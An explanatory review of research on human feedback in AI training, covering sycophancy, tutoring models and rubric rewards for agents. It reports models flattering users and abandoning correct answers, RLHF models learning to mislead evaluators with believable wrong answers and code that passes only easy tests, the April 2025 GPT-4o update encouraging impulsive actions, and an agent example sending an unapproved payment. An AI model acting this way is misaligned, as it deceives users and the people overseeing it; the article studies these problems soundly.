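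### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, or seek approval in other ways, at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked a factual question, then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user's question tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

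"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human feedback rewards agreement with the user, using 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the trainers' choices. No feature changed the chance that trainers would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most influential features, but trainers also favored truthful answers. Reinforcement learning can amplify even a small preference for agreement over many updates.

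Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions and compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement of the misconception. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who compared endorsements with explained corrections also usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

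The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each endorsement as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts and did not let the crowdworkers use the internet. The results show how people judge persuasive text on subjects they don't know and can't look up. They also suggest a practical remedy, which is for trainers to explain in their corrections why the user is wrong.

Human preferences only partly explain sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training must have contributed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 saved versions of open models from five families. Models that had only been pre-trained rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every post-trained version did. When the user suggested a different answer, most post-trained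 models gave up firmly held answers as often as weakly held ones. These results trace backing down to post-training as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of human feedback.

Trainers may also find sycophancy hard to label. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three suspected forms of it in 948 situations. A program that read only the model's text told the forms apart with 57.8% accuracy, although they were perfectly separable from the model's internal activity. Researchers don't agree on what to measure, either. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five definitions in use and noted that researchers had not checked whether people perceive the answers being studied as sycophantic.

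### Does RLHF teach models to mislead raters?

If trainers reward what looks correct, a model might get better at looking correct but not at the task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing small models before and after RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

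RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often. On reading questions, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after RLHF with a task-specific reward model. With a general reward model, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The students accepted 29.6% of faulty programs before RLHF and 47.9% after. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase.

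After RLHF, the models' wrong answers were harder to spot. Before it, a model might argue for option A and end up defending option B, which revealed the error. Afterward, its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on quick tests, which the programs passed. They passed because the reward was based on the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers had chosen this reward after a pilot study showed that people wrote only two or three simple tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

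In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the code and found serious problems with the reading experiment. The software had cut the stories so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model was never given the story. Neither the model being trained nor the reward model had much chance to learn what was true, so training could reward only persuasive arguments.

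When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only the version with the general reward model, and they did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team replied that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that withholding the story imitates the situation of real raters, who can't check a long document in a few minutes.

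The criticism doesn't invalidate the human results, because the evaluators had the passage and accepted more wrong answers. It does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. The programming result is somewhat stronger, because the software cut off only about 30% of the problems and the critics said they would be surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. Together, the two papers make a good case for giving trainers and reward models the source text, since without the story the model could raise its score only by sounding right, not by being right.

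### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding models for winning approval has misled people in real products, and they distinguish users' feedback from that of paid annotators. OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind involved user feedback. On April 24, 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

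The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the buttons.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. The company launched the model anyway, giving the favorable results more weight than a vague objection from a few experienced people. By Sunday, April 27, the sycophancy was clear.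 OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

These testers were employees with long experience of designing model behavior, not doctors or psychologists, so the episode is weak evidence about the value of professional knowledge. It does show that experienced testers can notice a problem before anyone has a way to measure it. A user can sincerely like an answer that encourages a bad decision, and a thumbs-up doesn't record what happened afterward. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to training and more ways for users to test models before release.

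### What helps people find errors?

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI built to help trainers notice mistakes. It reads a question and an answer and comments on possible faults. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it. OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT through RLHF.

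On code with naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. Those reviewers came from the pool that trained ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. Contractors who started with its comments, deleting some and adding others, wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model. This division of labor is sensible because checking a suspected error is easier than finding one in a long program. But a contractor who trusts the tool too much may mark down a correct answer.

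OpenAI tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a trainer had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique in view, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated flawless answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Still, a good deal of bad data had passed a human check. Because of the cost, McAleese and colleagues did not compare models trained on assisted and unassisted judgments, so they could only assume that catching more errors would produce a better model.

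Later work applied a related idea to training by cleaning up trainers' judgments after collection. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods on four sets of preference pairs. In one of the most successful, six reward models voted on each pair, and the pair was deleted if most of them disagreed with the recorded choice. This improved the trained model's average score on all four datasets, from 6.3 to 8.5 in the best case. On that same dataset, reversing the disputed labels instead lowered the score to 3.2. However, other models did the scoring, so the gains may partly reflect preferences they share with the reward models. The method could also discard what an expert adds, because if a physician spots an error that most of the reward models miss, the physician's judgment would be deleted.

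Giving trainers access to sources is one of the best-supported ways to help them catch false answers. The support comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues gave trainers search engines and other AI models. But the experiment also changed the procedure, so it can't show how much the search engine helped.

More time might help evaluators catch false answers, but these researchers did not test that separately. Wen's evaluators used their full three minutes on reading questions, both before and after RLHF, which suggests the limit mattered. The correct answers in that test came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. But the contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI had nearly an hour and still missed bugs that CriticGPT found.

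There is even less direct evidence on the effect of subject knowledge. Wen and colleagues say they did not compare evaluators of different ability. Hosking and colleagues found many more errors than their crowdworkers did, but they also checked more carefully and had designed the study. The closest evidence on missing knowledge comes from the OpenAI contractors. McAleese and colleagues attributed the bugs these contractors missed mainly to short reviews, and next to unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries. The contractors could run the code and consult the manuals, but this did not fully make up for never having used the library.

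## What do teachers' corrections change in an AI tutor?

Suppose a student works out 2r² − 4r for r = −2 and gets 0. The correct value is 16, because the first term is 8 and subtracting 4 × −2 adds another 8. The student subtracted 8 instead. An AI tutor could explain this in one message, or it could ask, "What is −4 times −2?" and wait. A crowdworker comparing the two replies could reasonably pick the explanation because it is correct, complete and quick, but a teacher might well pick the question, because students who find a mistake themselves are more likely to avoid it next time.

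Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025), in *TeachLM*, trace this conflict to ordinary post-training. They argue that companies tell trainers to make answers as complete as possible and conversations as short as possible, so the model spares students effort they need to make. *Launched*, a trial announcement from the British online mathematics platform Eedi, cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues on how this affects learning. Students did better while they had an unrestricted AI tutor, but on later tests without it they did significantly worse than students who had never had access to AI.

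Withholding the answer isn't always right either. A student who has understood the point wants to move on, and one who is completely lost may need an explanation. The better reply depends on the student and the lesson, and a record of only which reply was preferred leaves both out.

### How Google trained LearnLM

*LearnLM* (LearnLM Team, 2024) describes a version of Google's Gemini trained for teaching. After consulting schools and education companies, the Google team concluded that good teaching was too hard to define once for every age, subject and culture. It let teachers and software developers define it instead, and trained the model to follow their instructions.

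Every training conversation therefore began with an instruction describing the teaching wanted, such as "do not reveal the answer" or "use a motivating tone". In the demonstrations, each instruction described what the tutor in that conversation did. Vague instructions were counterproductive because training teaches the model to ignore an instruction that doesn't help it predict the tutor's next message.

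In the next stage, raters judged each of the model's replies on how well it followed the opening instruction. Google trained a reward model on these judgments and used it for reinforcement learning. Rating replies against the instruction largely removes the conflict from the data. If the instruction is to guide the student without giving the answer, the question about −4 times −2 should score higher than the explanation. A user who gives no such instruction can still get the explanation.

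The team also mixed the teaching data into the demonstrations, preference data and reinforcement learning used in Gemini's own post-training. For the first version of LearnLM, in May 2024, it had trained the model to teach in a separate step afterwards. The change was meant to let the model learn to teach without losing its reasoning, factual accuracy or safety training.

In training LearnLM, imitating demonstrations helped somewhat, but reinforcement learning was significantly more effective. The team argues that this is because judgments of replies capture fine distinctions in how a tutor follows an instruction over a long conversation. It gives no figures for the comparison. Its description of the training also omits the raters' qualifications, so LearnLM is better evidence for training on teaching data than for feedback from teachers.

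Experts evaluated LearnLM in two stages. In the first, people with advanced degrees and at least two years of tutoring experience played students in 49 scenarios, talking to LearnLM and to a rival model. In the second, another group of similar experts read the conversations and compared the two tutors. The paper gives the first group's size as both 186 and 168, and the second's as both 248 and 228. The two groups produced 2,360 conversations and 10,192 assessments.

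The second group preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13%. These figures are the average strength of preference on a seven-point scale, not the share of comparisons that LearnLM won. All of these models are now long out of date, but the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is still informative. LearnLM was built from that model, so the difference reflects the added teaching data.

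The experts who had played the students, however, had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude. Some praised LearnLM for making them work, while one complained that it was too reluctant to give an answer when the student clearly needed it. Better teaching was apparently easier to notice when reading a transcript than when taking part in the conversation. Neither group was made up of students trying to learn, and the team acknowledged that it was unclear whether high ratings would mean more learning.

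### Learning from real lessons

Perczel and Chow run Polygence, a company that pairs students with PhD-level mentors for research projects lasting several months. For TeachLM, they used records of more than 100,000 hours of this tutoring instead of commissioning training examples. They argue that paid trainers can't convincingly imitate students, and that an expert's teaching depends on having a real student to respond to. They report that in Google's early work, conversations in which contractors posed as students were too noisy to train on.

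The company transcribed the lessons, removed personal details and used Gemini to tidy the text, for example by deleting interjections such as "gotcha". It then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o to imitate the mentors' side of the conversation, without preference pairs or reinforcement learning. The lessons served as demonstrations, although the mentors had been teaching a student, not writing for a model.

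Before this training, models conversed very differently from the mentors:

| Measure | Human mentors | Most standard models |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | about 30% | 5–15% |
| Words per tutor turn | 72 | 150–300 |
| Questions per turn that asks any | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Turns before the tutor wraps up | 150–160 | 30–80 |
| Asks about coding experience before a coding project | almost always | 50–80% |

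A sixth measure was how much a tutor found out about the student's background and goals. Most standard models uncovered 40–45% of what the human mentor had learned.

Training on the lessons doubled the student's share of the conversation and increased the number of turns by 50%. The models asked one or two questions at a time. They also got better at finding out about the student, but this took much more training and they still missed a lot. Knowing what to ask a particular student is a subtler skill than brevity and turn-taking, which are visible in almost every line of a transcript.

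Perczel and colleagues obtained these results with simulated students. An ordinary model told to act as a student wrote about 66 words per turn, while real students talking to GPT-4 had written about 25, so the researchers trained a student model on the students' side of the lessons. They then ran ten conversations with each of ten simulated students. This made the test more realistic, but the simulated students and the tutor both came from Polygence's records, and tutors score higher on the measures when they resemble those records. The researchers call the measures proxies and say that optimizing for them alone would not guarantee good teaching. Members of their team also tried the tutor while posing as students, but the study did not measure any real student's learning.

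### What 17 teachers changed

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a seven-week trial in which teachers corrected LearnLM as it tutored students. Eedi and Google ran the trial in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. The 17 human tutors were all qualified teachers.

Students answered multiple-choice questions on Eedi's platform and received help if they got the first question on a topic wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a prewritten hint and 74 to chat with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a teacher working alone or LearnLM supervised by a teacher. The supervising teacher could approve, edit or replace each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it, and was told to revise it until it was good enough to send as their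 own.

Considerable expert input went into LearnLM's responses before any teacher edited them. Eedi links each wrong answer option to a known misconception, and the model received the question, the student's answer, the likely misconception and explanations of it. Its instructions were to ask short guiding questions and not to give the answer.

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The teachers approved 2,691 of them (74.4%) without changes and edited or replaced the other 926. The median edit changed 59 characters. The approval rate rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts in which the teachers changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji.

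Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, at 44.3%. The developers had worked to stop LearnLM from answering too soon, but teachers found that it went on questioning students for too long. It would ask a student who already had the right answer to explain it, and the teacher would let the student move on. One teacher recalled that students "just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question.

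Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone, such as by making a message sound less artificial or acknowledging a student the teacher had helped before. The study's main text lists pacing and tone as the two primary reasons for editing, but an appendix shows that 33.6% of edits were for "factual or contextual clarity", the second most common reason. These edits did not necessarily correct errors. In one, LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context", and the teacher's edited version asked how many students were in the class.

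### Did the students learn more?

The researchers measured whether students corrected their original mistake, whether they answered any later question on the same topic correctly, and whether they got the first question on the next topic right. The table gives the estimated success rates, adjusted for students' earlier performance, with 95% credible intervals. Under the researchers' statistical model, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

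| Outcome | Prewritten hint | Teacher alone | LearnLM with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Answered any later question on the topic correctly | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| Got the next topic's first question right | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

Both kinds of tutoring were clearly better than a hint at helping students correct mistakes, and they differed little from each other. On the next topic, students whose chats had involved LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those who had chatted with a teacher alone. The interval for this difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a large advantage. The researchers estimated the probability of some advantage at 93.6%.

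That result from a small trial is promising, but it concerns one multiple-choice question answered the same day, which is weak evidence of lasting learning. Mr Barton Maths Podcast's *Building an AI tutor with Google DeepMind* offers the likely explanation that LearnLM kept questioning students where teachers short of time stopped sooner. If so, some of the teachers' pacing edits may have removed questions that helped students learn, though they may equally have kept students from giving up. The trial can't distinguish these effects because it had no group that received LearnLM's drafts unedited.

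Some of the advantage may also have come from the teachers, since students in supervised chats had both the model's suggestions and an experienced teacher's judgment. Three of the five teachers interviewed said they had learned from LearnLM's drafts. If they used what they had learned when teaching alone, the trial would understate the benefit of working with the model.

### How safe was the tutor?

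The LearnLM Team and Eedi reported no harmful content and five factual errors in 3,617 drafts (0.1%). The errors were minor. In one, LearnLM misread a student's answer of "Impossible" as "Certain", and in another it inserted the Chinese word for "triangle".

The study's detailed account describes a review of only the edited and replaced messages, although the study says elsewhere that the researchers audited all the drafts. After the trial, Gemini sorted the edits by purpose, researchers refined the categories, and two expert tutors checked each pair of original and edited messages, flagging anything harmful or false. The 2,691 drafts that teachers had approved unchanged received no further check.

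The five errors therefore came from a review of 926 messages, a rate of about 0.5%. The published figure of 0.1% is correct only if none of the approved drafts contained an error. Teachers probably caught most errors, since the mathematics was simple and they had the answers. However, they were often supervising several chats at once, and OpenAI's trainers had missed problems even in answers they rated "flawless". Having teachers with more time reread a sample of the approved drafts would have been an easy way to check.

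Even a perfect review couldn't establish how LearnLM behaves alone, because each edit changed what the student saw, and with it the student's reply and LearnLM's next draft. Without a teacher, a misreading might have confused the student and led to further errors, and an impatient student might have started trying to provoke the model. The trial supports the conclusion that a qualified teacher can safely use LearnLM to draft messages about questions with known answers. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* goes beyond this evidence when it takes the results to suggest that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own".

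Supervision also limits the savings. In a small simulation after the trial, teachers could manage 3.5 supervised chats at once, compared with 2.3 when they wrote every message. But supervised chats took longer, so the estimated cost per chat fell only from about £1.00 to £0.86.

### Could the edits improve the model?

Each of the 926 edits could become a preference pair, with the teacher's message as the chosen answer and LearnLM's draft as the rejected one. These pairs would be unusually valuable because the model wrote the drafts for real students and experienced teachers corrected them in context. But the teachers made the edits to help the student, and the researchers did not report training LearnLM on them, so the trial doesn't show that teachers' corrections improve an AI tutor.

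Training on teachers' edits might also have unwanted effects. If the edits came without reasons, a deleted emoji would count as much as a decision to stop questioning a frustrated student. Because so many edits let students move on sooner, a model might learn to stop questioning everyone sooner, including students who had guessed. Developers could first sort the edits by purpose, as the researchers did for their analysis, and give the model the information that led the teacher to intervene.

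Training a model to tutor can also make it less accurate. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 88 studies, cites a 2024 finding that training on conversations between students and tutors lowered a model's factual accuracy and weakened its reasoning. This may be because tutors' messages are full of hints and questions, with few stated facts or complete solutions for the model to learn from. Google mixed teaching data with the rest of Gemini's training to try to prevent this kind of loss.

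Newer results are more encouraging, though uneven. Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, trained small models in two stages to respond to students' solutions. The models first imitated tutoring conversations, then learned from 29,390 preference pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO). To make the pairs, GPT-5 wrote a good reply to an incorrect solution, and GPT-4.1 rewrote it to introduce a specific flaw, such as stating something false or giving away the final answer. Human teachers wrote the tutor's part in only one of the collections of conversations, which supplied about 9% of the turns used for imitation.

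GPT-5 then checked 1,000 replies from each model for factual errors, including misquoted numbers. The table gives the share of replies with no such errors. The trained models also received the correct solution and a note on whether the student was right.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 59.7% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 38.1% | 84.4% | 66.7% |

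Imitation greatly improved both models. DPO then undid much of the gain in GPT-4.1-nano, mostly in replies to students who had been right. Its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 63.2% for those students and from 75.6% to 70.6% for students who had made a mistake. All the preference pairs came from incorrect solutions, so the model may have learned to expect a mistake. Teachers' corrections could have the same effect if developers collected them only when something had gone wrong.

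Qwen3-8B often copied the wrong number from the problem or the student's work, so the researchers targeted this error with 20,000 more pairs, made by altering numbers in good replies. Repeating DPO with these pairs raised the model's accuracy from 60.1% to 70.1%. In a small comparison by ten language-technology students and professors, the resulting model beat GPT-5 54.3% of the time. One of the most common objections to GPT-5 was that it revealed the final answer.

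This suggests that teachers could sensibly spend their time identifying a recurring fault and let a program generate thousands of examples of it. Petukhova and colleagues considered preference data written entirely by expert tutors too expensive. They didn't test whether students learned more from their models, and such tests are rare. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, ten measured whether people learned, and only one tested whether people remembered what they learned later or could apply it to new material.

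In a five-month high school experiment in their survey, researchers used reinforcement learning to choose which problem each student should practice next, without using judgments of individual replies. Those students did better on a final exam taken without AI than students who received the problems in a fixed order.

### Larger trials

Eedi followed its first trial with one about nine times as large, announcing that 1,525 students at ten schools would take part and that a human tutor would again review every message from the AI. The plan, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), assigned each student to one kind of help for the whole trial: standard materials, a human tutor, or one of two AI tutors, only one of which had access to the student's history. The main outcome was a standardized mathematics test, taken before and after the trial.

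In December 2026, The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reported results from what appears to be this trial. Eedi's tutor matched human tutors in helping students as they worked, but it did not improve their standardized test scores. This makes the 5.5-point advantage in the first trial look less important, because success on the next question apparently didn't carry over to a broader test. A small benefit could still have gone undetected. With the 1,200 students originally planned, Eedi Labs expected to have a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two AI tutors. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely students' scores vary.)

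Test results have been better in trials where AI tutors worked without a person approving each message. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reported on an eight-week trial of Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which grew out of LearnLM. The trial enrolled 1,763 students, and *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) analyzed 1,423 of them. Mathematics scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more in classes that used the tool than in classes with ordinary lessons. Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2% of its messages.

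Teachers were still essential to this trial. They set the objectives, planned the lessons and led discussions while students used Gemini. The result reflects both their teaching and the tool, so it doesn't isolate the effect of LearnLM's training. Students who were already stronger in mathematics benefited most, which is a concern because many hope the tool will help those who are behind.

*One Click Away* (2026) found smaller gains in a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The researchers had set Khanmigo to coach students instead of giving answers. Students assigned to use it in their daily remedial sessions gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The estimated effect of a full year of active use was 0.14 standard deviations.

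The strongest university-level evidence for involving teachers comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which included 7,200 students. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and their students did better in supervised exams. Instructors can evidently help by deciding what a tool should do in their course, without correcting its individual answers. A tool that doesn't suit the course can do harm. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts a trial that found possible benefits for struggling middle-school students with another in which an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and lowered their grades.

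Comparisons of AI and human tutors have produced conflicting results. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) found in *StudentBench* that, among 2,383 participants, AI and expert human tutoring produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. But Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI tutoring in mathematics was less effective than one-to-one human teaching, though largely accurate. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), which appears to cover the same study, adds that one AI tutor struggled to give students high-quality feedback. Most of the Eedi teachers' edits also suggest that a tutor can be right about the mathematics and still respond poorly to the student.

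None of these trials compared an AI tutor trained on teachers' corrections with the same tutor without that training. Eedi's next trial, *Bridging the Gap* (unrelated to the survey of the same name mentioned earlier), won't either. It will test the platform's effect on about 5,900 students during the 2026–27 school year, with particular attention to those from low-income families.

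## How do experts train agents?

Suppose a company asks an agent to check a year of supplier payments and report any invoice the company paid twice. The agent opens the ledger, searches a folder of invoices, matches hundreds of amounts and writes a memo to the finance director, taking perhaps 80 steps. At step 12 it misreads a currency, so the total in the memo is wrong. An accountant comparing two of these memos has to redo much of the work to judge either one, whereas a teacher correcting LearnLM had one short message to read. Even if the accountant picks the better memo, developers don't learn from that choice that step 12 was the problem. Training on the choice makes the whole preferred attempt more likely, including its mistakes.

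Agents are easier to train for programming because a computer can run their code to test whether it works. Even there, checking the result can miss bad work along the way. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics training that penalizes spurious reasoning even when the final answer is correct. Most professional work has no automatic check, so AI companies pay professionals to write one.

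### What professionals supply

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 trainers for *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes the feature's opening. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, contains a translation.

Many of these trainers worked for Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data. In what Mercor calls "world-building", lawyers, bankers or consultants role-play a team at an imaginary firm. Each team gets its own email, calendar and chat, and produces a hundred or more files about one piece of business, such as a mining company's decision whether to enter the data-center market. Another team then uses the files to write tasks that the model fails, since laboratories sometimes want only those.

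Trainers also write a worked solution to each task, and some explain the reasoning behind every step. Finally, they write a rubric for grading the result.

A professional can also correct the agent's own attempt. The accountant would find the misread currency in the record and write what the agent should have done there. Developers could restart the agent from that point, or make a preference pair from the wrong step and the corrected one, which share the same first 11 steps. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that labels on individual steps guide training more closely but are expensive. For the payments task, someone would have to read up to 80 steps of every attempt.

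### How a rubric becomes a reward

An accountant's rubric for the payments task might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Finds all three duplicate payments | +5 |
| Gives the correct total | +4 |
| Cites the records for each duplicate | +2 |
| Keeps the memo to one page | +1 |
| Sends a payment without approval | −8 |

As with HealthBench, a judge model applies the criteria, and the attempt's share of the 12 available points becomes its reward.

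Many rubric experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In the group below, the average is 5.5 points and the standard deviation is 5.

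| Attempt | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything and sends no payment | 12 | 1.00 | +1.3 |
| Finds the duplicates and writes one page, but omits the total and records | 6 | 0.50 | +0.1 |
| Does everything, but also sends an unapproved payment | 4 | 0.33 | −0.3 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0.00 | −1.1 |

With a penalty of eight points, training would discourage the unapproved payment less than it discourages doing nothing. With a penalty of 20 points, the advantage of the attempt with the unapproved payment falls to −1.2 and that of doing nothing rises to −0.3. The penalty the accountant chooses therefore determines whether the agent learns that no memo is better than an unapproved payment. Even a large penalty has no effect if the agent sends an unapproved payment in every attempt in the group, because all the attempts lose the same number of points and comparing them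 with the average cancels the loss.

Some developers instead award the points for avoiding the dangerous action, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) do in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Doing nothing then earns 8 of 20 possible points, or 0.40. The advantages don't change, because the gaps between attempts keep the same proportions.

A rubric also lets the model learn from attempts that all fall short. Suppose an agent completes a task 10% of the time and makes eight attempts. The chance that all eight fail is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%. When that happens with only pass/fail grades, every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Points for partial success would give a near miss a higher reward than a hopeless attempt.

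*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the investment company Vanguard. The researchers trained the part of a search agent that rewrites a user's question as a query, so the reward applied to this intermediate step and not to the final answer. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria, such as whether the query kept the user's meaning, and a judge model applied them throughout training.

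| Reward | Groups with any difference in reward | Answer in the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting or training | – | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search results plus the experts' rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

With pass-or-fail training, the agent did worse than if it had searched for the user's exact words. Grading the search results more finely gave GRPO a much more informative training signal, but the agent still only matched the exact-word search. The rubric added a modest two points, though Bansal and colleagues didn't test a rubric written by a model without the experts. They tested the agent on Natural Questions, a general question-answering dataset, although they had designed the method for specialist fields such as finance.

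### Are expert-written rubrics better?

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI made the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. In their main training setup, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. The experiment tested written answers to medical questions, not agents.

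| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Overall grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Overall grade, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model that had a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by physicians beat those that a model wrote unaided. But a model's rubrics did at least as well as the physicians' when it had a reference answer, which Gunjal and colleagues treat as a stand-in for expert guidance. An expert may therefore be able to write one good answer and leave the criteria to a model. Imitating experts' answers gave the worst result in the table, which suggests that an answer can be a poor example to imitate and still help a model decide what to reward.

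These differences are less certain than they look in the table. The unaided rubrics came from o3-mini. When GPT-4o wrote them instead, also without reference answers, the score was 34.2%, almost the same as with the physicians' rubrics. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the paper's main evaluations, so the trained models may partly have learned to give answers that it scores highly.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) found a much larger gap when models used rubrics to choose between two answers. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human verdict on 58.0% of 1,147 pairs when it used rubrics it had written itself, and on 85.3% when it used rubrics from human annotators. The pairs were unusually hard because the researchers looked for cases where the worse answer was longer, more polished or more confident, or where a sound conclusion hid faulty reasoning. The experiment measured judging,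 not training, so the 27-point gap may not produce as large a difference in a trained model.

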